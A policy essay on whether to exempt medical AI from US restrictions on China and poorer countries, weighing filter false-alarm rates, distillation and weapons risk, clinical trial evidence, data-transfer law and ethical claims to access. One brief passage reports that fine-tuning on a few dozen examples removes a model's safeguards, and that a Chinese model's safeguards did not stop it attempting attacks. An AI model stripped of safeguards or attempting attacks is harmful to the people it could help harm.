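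Even a low rate of false alarms would matter in a service of this size. The 100 hospitals would ask 500,000 questions a day, so a filter that wrongly stopped 1% of legitimate questions would stop about 5,000 a day, or one for each doctor every two weeks. If one question in a million were dangerous, the hospitals would ask one every two days. Even if the filter caught every one of these, it would also stop about 10,000 innocent questions for each. Nobody could read all the stopped questions, so most decisions would have to stay automatic. Passing stopped questions to a weaker model makes this bearable, provided that the weaker model is good enough for the patient.

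### How laboratories vet biologists

American companies have created programmes that vet researchers whose work the filters block and then relax the filters for them. OpenAI opened its specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, to qualified organisations in the United States in April 2026 and to eligible ones worldwide in September. OpenAI requires research with a clear public benefit, controls against misuse and secure accounts. A separate scheme, described in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, gives selected institutions more detailed answers in areas with both good and harmful uses. OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers.

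Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers Mythos 5.1 with a filter meant for professional research. Anthropic developed it with the US government, and in September the model was available only to American organisations. Anthropic says that even researchers who apply for free credits for its ordinary models have to pass a biosecurity assessment.

Such access could bring large benefits. Anthropic reported that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to 12 chosen targets did so in laboratory tests, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. Designing such proteins is an early step in developing many drugs.

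None of these programmes seems designed for a rival country. OpenAI does not serve China, and its requirements would give less protection there. It asks an applicant to guard against insiders who might misuse the model, and trusts the applicant's management to act on suspicions. In a rival's cancer institute, the greatest worry would be that the state itself would order the misuse and the managers could not refuse. According to Anthropic's August announcement, American intelligence agencies believe that several governments probably still have biological or chemical weapons programmes.

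The medical service could therefore offer ordinary clinicians what Fable offers the public, without relaxed filters. This would help a doctor choose between two chemotherapy regimens, but it would not help a research team develop a new one. Patients would lose some benefit in the long run, though a collaboration in which vetted foreign scientists ran the model themselves and shared selected results could recover part of it.

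### A narrow model, a filtered one or released weights

A provider could avoid some of these problems by offering a different kind of model. The table compares the main options.

| What the provider offers | Distillation | Resold accounts | Dangerous biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model that does one diagnostic job, such as reading mammograms | Exposes one skill | Little to sell | Almost no risk, because it cannot discuss biology |
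| Hosted model for biological research | Exposes research skills | Valuable to a weapons laboratory | High risk unless the provider can trust the user |
| Hosted general model, filtered for patient care | Topic limits and an older model reduce the loss | Topic and daily limits lower the value | Depends on the filter |
| Released weights of a general model | Unnecessary, since the recipient has the model | No accounts to control | Users can remove the safeguards |

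A narrow model is safe only if its subject has little overlap with weapons. A program that marks tumours on scans avoids all three leaks, and a government could permit it with hardly any checks. GPT-Rosalind is also specialised, but in the subject where medicine and weapons overlap most.

The filtered general model leaves more risk but would help with many more patients. Unlike a tumour-marking program, it could help a doctor make sense of a confusing set of symptoms, check a rare drug interaction or understand a foreign discharge letter.

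Releasing the weights would suit hospitals that want independence, but the provider would lose every control in the design at once. Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that training on a few dozen examples can remove a model's safeguards in minutes.

American weights might also add fairly little in China, which already has strong models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. In British and American government tests, it was well behind the best American models at hacking but ahead of earlier downloadable ones, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Stored at four bits per parameter, K3 would need about 1.4 terabytes, more than twice the memory of a server with eight H100s. Most hospitals would therefore still need a hosted service, which a Chinese company could also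 provide.

### Why Beijing might refuse

The Chinese government might reject the service even if the US government approved it. Patients' records would leave the country or pass through a foreign company's filters. Removing names protects privacy only partly, since a rare disease and a home town can identify someone, and some patients would be generals or senior officials. Doctors' questions would also reveal information in aggregate. If doctors in one province suddenly began asking about an unusual pneumonia, an American company would see the pattern, possibly before the Chinese government had decided what to announce.

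Dependence would also worry Beijing. Businesses and governments in countries allied to the United States lost Fable in June without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy, Woodward and Rogoyski note. China could expect no better treatment in a crisis over Taiwan. It has already discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia chips, even though chips, unlike a hosted model, keep working after a dispute.

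The provider could reduce the harm of a sudden withdrawal by promising several months' notice, and Commerce could write the same period into the licence. But the June order took effect immediately, and Commerce would surely keep the power to issue another like it. So hospitals would still need a second model, probably a Chinese one, and their doctors would have to practise with it often enough to switch overnight. A hospital with such a backup would lose less when the American service stopped, but it would also need that service less.

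## What patients in China would gain, and whether it is owed to them

Many Chinese hospitals already run a domestic model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model for free download in January 2025. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for announcements about R1 on the websites and social media accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals. The first hospital reported using a DeepSeek model on 10 February, and by late June 48 of the 100 had done so. The newsletter China Innovation Watch puts the national total at more than 700.

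Doctors in these hospitals already use an AI model, so an American exemption would help their patients only to the extent that the American model is better.

### What Chinese hospitals already have

Jiang and colleagues found 58 DeepSeek systems in the 48 hospitals. The hospitals intended 35 to help with diagnosis, 29 to help write records and 23 to recommend treatments. DeepSeek is only one of many suppliers. According to Yicai's *Shanghai’s Top Hospitals Race to Deploy Medical LLMs*, China has around 300 medical language models.

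Smaller hospitals tend to use weaker versions. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked at ten early adopters outside the top 20. All ten ran the model on their own computers, but only two had the full R1, with 671 billion parameters. The rest used cut-down versions with 32 or 70 billion. Lv and colleagues estimate that the full model costs a hospital at least 2 million yuan (about $280,000) a year and the 32-billion version 100,000 to 300,000 yuan. The army's main hospital in Beijing runs R1 on Huawei chips, so withholding American models would not stop military hospitals from using AI.

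Patients also consult AI directly. OneStop ESG reports that Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, says its health app had about 30 million monthly users in January 2026 and handled more than 10 million questions a day. That is 20 times as many questions as the 100 hospitals in the earlier example would send to an American model.

Wide use does not prove that the care is good. Only 21 of the 58 announcements that Jiang and colleagues found mentioned any testing before the hospital started using the system, and none described the method. The researchers also found 27 published studies of DeepSeek in medicine, but half used 21 cases or fewer.

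Comparisons with American models go out of date quickly. Lv and colleagues write that R1 performs about as well as OpenAI's o1, but developers in both countries have since released much stronger models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 lagged behind the best American models in hacking tests, but those results are weak evidence of whether it would miss a tumour. Nobody seems to have published a large comparison of the newest Chinese and American models on real patients.

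### Fewer errors, but no proof of healthier patients

The best evidence on AI in everyday care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which runs the patient's record through OpenAI's GPT-4o as the clinician fills it in. The tool shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician has to read a red warning before going on.

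*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent doctors checked a sample of the records for mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

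These are large effects, but there are reasons for caution. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. The doctors also judged the care from written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. That difference could easily be due to chance.

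*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients did better with the tool. The researchers randomly gave it to about half of 103 clinical officers at Penda and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

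Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Their central estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial was too small to show whether AI reduces failures, because the researchers had planned it to detect a halving. They report that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

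The trial did confirm that clinicians with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. It also showed that they often disregarded good advice. A panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of these 1,000 decisions unjustified.

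*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 2,069 patients at two crowded hospitals in western China. Some were randomly assigned to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The chatbot asked about their symptoms and wrote a summary with possible diagnoses, which the specialist read in about 15 seconds.

Consultations then took 3.1 minutes on average instead of 4.4, and patients found it easier to communicate with the doctor. Doctors in the trial saw about 15% more patients per shift than similar doctors outside it. But patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have affected their answers, and the researchers did not test whether anyone recovered sooner. The chatbot ran on a small OpenAI model, although China is not on OpenAI's list of supported countries.

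### How much would a better model add?

None of these trials used the strongest model on sale at the time. Penda preferred a fast model because advice that arrives after the clinician has explained the treatment is hard to act on. It also designed the tool so that any general model could replace GPT-4o. Korom and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to better care is now getting models into use in clinics, and Penda's experience supports this. Clinicians used an earlier version of the tool, which they had to open with a click, in only about 60% of visits. Before that, rule-based reminders without AI, together with other improvements, had raised compliance with national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year.

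A hospital can also make a good model worse by training it on its doctors' consultations. Tao and colleagues trained a copy of their chatbot on recordings of 515 consultations in Chinese clinics. The copy reproduced the doctors' bad habits, including their unfriendly tone, and failed to give a diagnosis in 30% of simulated cases.

Much of what limits care in China, such as crowded hospitals and fragmented data, has nothing to do with the quality of the AI model. Chinese hospitals received 4.26 billion visits in 2023, partly because patients go straight to large hospitals instead of seeing a local doctor first. Only 59% of public hospitals offered appointments. China Innovation Watch cites a survey in which 19.7% of hospitals had fully integrated data management, and reports that Huashan Hospital in Shanghai had 186 core systems on its internal network. If a doctor has four minutes for a patient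 and the test results are in another system, an excellent model may help little more than a good one.

The trials cannot rule out a larger benefit from newer models, because results take a year or more to appear and GPT-4o dates from 2024. A stronger model should help most with rare diseases and confusing combinations of symptoms. It could also help more with research, but Chinese patients would not get that benefit from the hosted service described earlier, which would withhold much of the biology that researchers need.

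Suppose each of the 125 million questions that doctors at the 100 hospitals ask in a year concerns a separate visit, and that AI help prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 visits, the central estimate from Kenya. If an American model prevents a tenth more failures than a Chinese one, it would prevent an additional 62,500 a year, or slightly more than one for each of the 50,000 doctors. At seven cents a question, the service would cost $8.75 million a year, or $140 for each additional failure prevented.

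The assumption of a tenth is a guess. If the two models are equally good in practice, the benefit is zero. Shanghai's specialists also have far more training than Kenyan clinical officers and probably make fewer mistakes that a model could catch. Most treatment failures are not disasters, since they include patients who come back with the same cough. But if even one failure in a hundred were a missed cancer, $140 would be a very low price.

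The benefit would also be temporary. If Chinese medical models are a year behind American ones, patients would get each improvement a year late without the exemption. That may be too late for someone with a fast-growing tumour, but for most patients a year's delay is a much smaller loss than never getting the improvement.

### A country without its own models

A hospital in Havana would gain more than one in Shanghai. The Havana hospital can download the same DeepSeek weights, but running the full R1 for a year would cost about four-fifths of the $343,000 that Cuba spent on American medical products in 2024. It would also need steady electricity. A hosted model would be much cheaper. GPT-4o cost four cents per patient in the Kenyan trial, so a million visits would cost $40,000.

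Leakage would also be smaller, because Cuba has no company likely to use millions of answers to train a frontier model. The main danger would be a foreign company using Cuban accounts, which a provider could limit by capping the number of questions. Yet AI companies' country lists often treat such places much as they treat China. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) lists Libya, Myanmar and Venezuela among the countries Anthropic excluded in January 2025, and none of the three has a frontier AI industry.

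A hosted model would not solve these countries' other problems. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and a correct prescription doesn't help a patient whose pharmacy has no medicine. A Chinese company could also offer the service instead of an American one. But the argument for an exemption is considerably stronger in these countries than in China, because patients may have no other model and their governments have little use for any capability that leaked.

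### Sharing results instead of capability

A patient with lung cancer can benefit from a drug designed with AI without using the model. An American company that designs such a drug can sell it in China or license a Chinese manufacturer to make it, without giving anyone access to the model. Sharing products rather than access works best for research, the field in which direct access to a model is most dangerous.

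A new drug, however, usually takes many years to reach patients. The company developing it also decides which diseases to work on, and may neglect cancers of the stomach and oesophagus, which are much more common in China than in the United States. Doctors also need a diagnosis before they can choose a drug. To get one, a hospital could send a scan or tissue sample abroad and receive a report.

Some results leak more than others:

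| What is shared | What patients gain | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| A finished drug | Treatment | The molecule, which chemists can copy, but not the model that found it |
| A diagnostic device or program that does one job | Earlier diagnosis | That one skill |
| Predicted protein structures | New drugs, eventually | Training data for protein models, and possibly knowledge about toxins |
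| Patient records from clinical trials | Better evidence about which treatments work | Training data and private information about the patients |

Sharing an AI model's results can pass on its capability. Google DeepMind has published more than 200 million protein structures predicted by its AlphaFold model, and drug researchers worldwide use them. In 2022 researchers at Meta used AlphaFold to predict 12 million structures and trained a protein-design model on them. Training one model on another's outputs is distillation, even when those outputs are protein structures rather than a chatbot's answers. A model learns almost nothing from a single structure, so a government could share the structures relevant to one disease and still withhold a collection of millions.

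The number of results is a poor guide to risk when a single one can be dangerous. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) separates the risk of advancing a rival's capabilities from the risks of revealing sensitive information and creating opportunities for harm. The same distinction is useful in medicine, where the structure of a modified toxin would do little for a rival's AI industry but might help someone make a weapon.

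American law already separates some medical uses of patient data from others. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 restricts transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. *The US AI health data collision* (Sherman, 2026) reports that an American company may not sell or license such data to those countries if, over 12 months, the transfers cover more than 10,000 people's health records or more than 100 people's genomes. The limit is 1,000 people for certain other biological data, such as large-scale measurements of proteins.

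If a Chinese contractor or employee would see the health records, the company can go ahead once it has security measures such as masking and encryption in place. It cannot give them access to genomic data above the threshold at all.

The rule's exemptions favour treatments that already exist over tools that someone might build with the data. They cover data connected with the authorisation of drugs, biological products and medical devices, as well as other clinical investigations and the monitoring of products already on sale. A company that tested a cancer drug on 12,000 Americans could therefore give the Chinese regulator the records it needs to approve the drug. The company could not sell the same records to a Shanghai AI developer that wanted to train a diagnostic model, even if the model would save lives.

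Sherman notes that the rule can also affect transfers of AI models. But it protects only Americans' data, so it does not prevent anyone from selling a drug or publishing a protein structure. American agencies and universities also publish many medical scans and records with the names removed, and anyone can download some of them.

Chinese law, in turn, restricts what data can leave the country. *Balancing openness and control* (Thibaut 2026) advises foreign companies to assume that many kinds of sensitive health data will have to stay in China. Beijing permits some joint research, particularly on cancer, but normally with a strong Chinese partner and under official supervision. Draft rules from May 2026 would loosen the limits on lower-risk work while keeping tight control of genomic data. Every question about a patient sent to an American model hosted abroad would be subject to these rules.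 A drug or a diagnostic program installed in a hospital would mostly avoid them, because patients' records could stay in the hospital.

### Is access owed to patients?

The moral argument for an exemption has three premises:

1. A government should not impose harm on civilians that it could avoid.
2. Restricting AI harms some patients.
3. A medical exemption would prevent this harm at a tolerable risk.

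If all three are true, the government ought to grant the exemption, and doing so is more than generosity.

Most people would accept the premise about avoidable harm, but they disagree about when harm is avoidable. In a 1999 essay, Joy Gordon, who studied the holds on medical goods for Iraq, compared sanctions to a siege. In both, the people with the least power suffer first, while the leaders responsible can protect themselves. The political theorist James Pattison defended some sanctions in *The Morality of Sanctions* (2015) because war or doing nothing may be worse. Even on his view, a government needs a good reason to impose a harm that it could remove without weakening its policy.

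It is much less clear that restricting AI harms anyone. A company that has never served the Shanghai hospital has left the patients there no worse off than if the company had never existed. The Iranian children with blistering skin, by contrast, lost dressings they had been using. On this reply, refusing to share a new technology may be ungenerous, but it does not harm the people who go without it.

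The reply works better for a company than for a government. Anthropic declines to help when it decides not to sell in China, whereas the US government prevents someone else from helping when it forbids a willing company to sell to a willing hospital. The American remote computing rule goes further, because it can stop a data centre in Malaysia from serving a Chinese customer. Withdrawing a service is also worse than never offering it. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country which has planned around shared AI may be more vulnerable after losing it than it was before it had access.

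Even so, the harm can't be greater than what patients lose by using the next best model. For most patients in large Chinese hospitals, that loss is probably small.

The human right to science could support the patients' claim without settling the dispute about harm, because people may have a claim to help even from someone who has not injured them. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". A later treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, contains a similar right. China has ratified it, but the United States has only signed it.

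In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies. They think human rights support this claim most strongly when a technology is the only way, or the best feasible way, to meet a basic need such as health. They accept that many ordinary uses of AI may not yet meet this condition. They also acknowledge doubts about whether the duty falls on companies or only on states, and they say the claim weakens once people's basic needs are met. Patients at a Shanghai hospital that already runs DeepSeek therefore have a fairly weak claim, while patients at a clinic with no specialist and no AI model have a much stronger one.

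Some of their other arguments don't depend on need. One is that nobody deserves to be born in a country with better technology. Another is that inventors build on knowledge that people everywhere helped create. For example, nearly all large AI models use residual connections, a design that researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing made popular in 2015.

But a claim to the benefits of AI may not require access to the AI itself. Selling a hospital a drug developed with AI, or reading its scans for it, could satisfy much of the claim. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also say that human rights limit how people may use a technology, and that uses such as surveillance by authoritarian states should be restricted. A right to benefit from science therefore gives Chinese patients little claim to the weights of a general model, which police could use as easily as doctors could.

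Whether the risk is tolerable depends on what is exempted. Exempting a program that marks tumours carries almost no risk, and even the chips for a national medical service would add only about 0.3% to China's estimated computing power.

Critics reply that substitution would still help the rival's state, an argument similar to one made against aid to North Korea. A leading hospital that switched from DeepSeek to an American service would free its own chips for other uses, but a rural clinic without AI has none to free. An exemption for clinics that lack a model would therefore do more good and help the state less than one for China's most famous hospitals, although those hospitals would find it easier to apply.

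Another objection is that exemptions can make a harsh policy look acceptable. US officials answered complaints about sanctions on Iran by pointing out that they had never sanctioned medicine, even when no bank would handle payments for it. An official could likewise defend AI restrictions by citing a medical exemption that no hospital had managed to use. This is a good reason to distrust exemptions that exist only on paper, but a weak reason to refuse one that works, because refusing it would leave patients without help in the hope that public anger might later change the policy.

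On present evidence, patients in China have a strong claim to finished medical products, which help them at very little risk. They have a weaker claim to a hosted general model and almost none to frontier model weights or large numbers of chips. The claim to a hosted model would be stronger if a trial showed that American models saved lives that Chinese ones did not.

### Would sharing serve American interests?

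A government that owes a rival's patients nothing might still gain by helping them. Dennis and colleagues describe several ways a leading AI country could benefit from sharing. A country that expects to share in the benefits has less to fear from losing the race to build advanced AI, so it may take fewer risks to win. The leading country could also make access conditional on safety standards. Some sharing protects both sides. For example, the United States gives China data on objects in orbit because a satellite collision would endanger everyone's satellites.

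They suggest that the United States might consider "restricted and conditional" sharing with competitors if it became extremely dominant in AI, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They add that such sharing would face greater political and security difficulties than sharing with other countries.

Others have proposed similar bargains for more than medicine. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, takes nuclear energy as his model. Under his proposal, only countries that accepted international safeguards on frontier AI could import advanced chips. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, raise as a research question whether benefit sharing might help rivals move from threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects to a verified agreement. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in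 *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, focus mainly on people in poorer countries, whom current AI development may leave out.

Several objections that Dennis and colleagues discuss are especially strong in the case of Chinese hospitals. Sharing may be redundant, because China has its own models. It may also backfire. They cite work suggesting that technology which narrows the gap between two countries can encourage the one behind to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. A filtered medical service would barely narrow the gap, but for the same reason it would do little to reassure Beijing. It would also cost a tiny fraction of what Tencent alone had planned to spend on Nvidia chips. American promises may also not be credible after the June order against Anthropic's models.

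The strategic case also conflicts with the moral one. A promise of access can influence Beijing only if Washington is prepared to withhold it, but a woman with breast cancer in Shanghai has the same claim to treatment whether or not her government signs an AI treaty. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the dangers of benefit sharing for similar reasons. Washington could avoid the conflict by bargaining over chips and commercial access but not medical help.

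Infectious disease gives the United States a more direct reason to share. If Chinese clinics recognised a new epidemic a week earlier, Americans would have another week to prepare, and neither government would need to trust the other's intentions. Detailed help with virology would be dangerous, but a program that detects an unusual cluster of pneumonia in clinic records needs little of that knowledge. It could run on Chinese computers, so Beijing would not have to let an American company see its outbreak data first. The United States would benefit only if Beijing then told other countries what the program had found.
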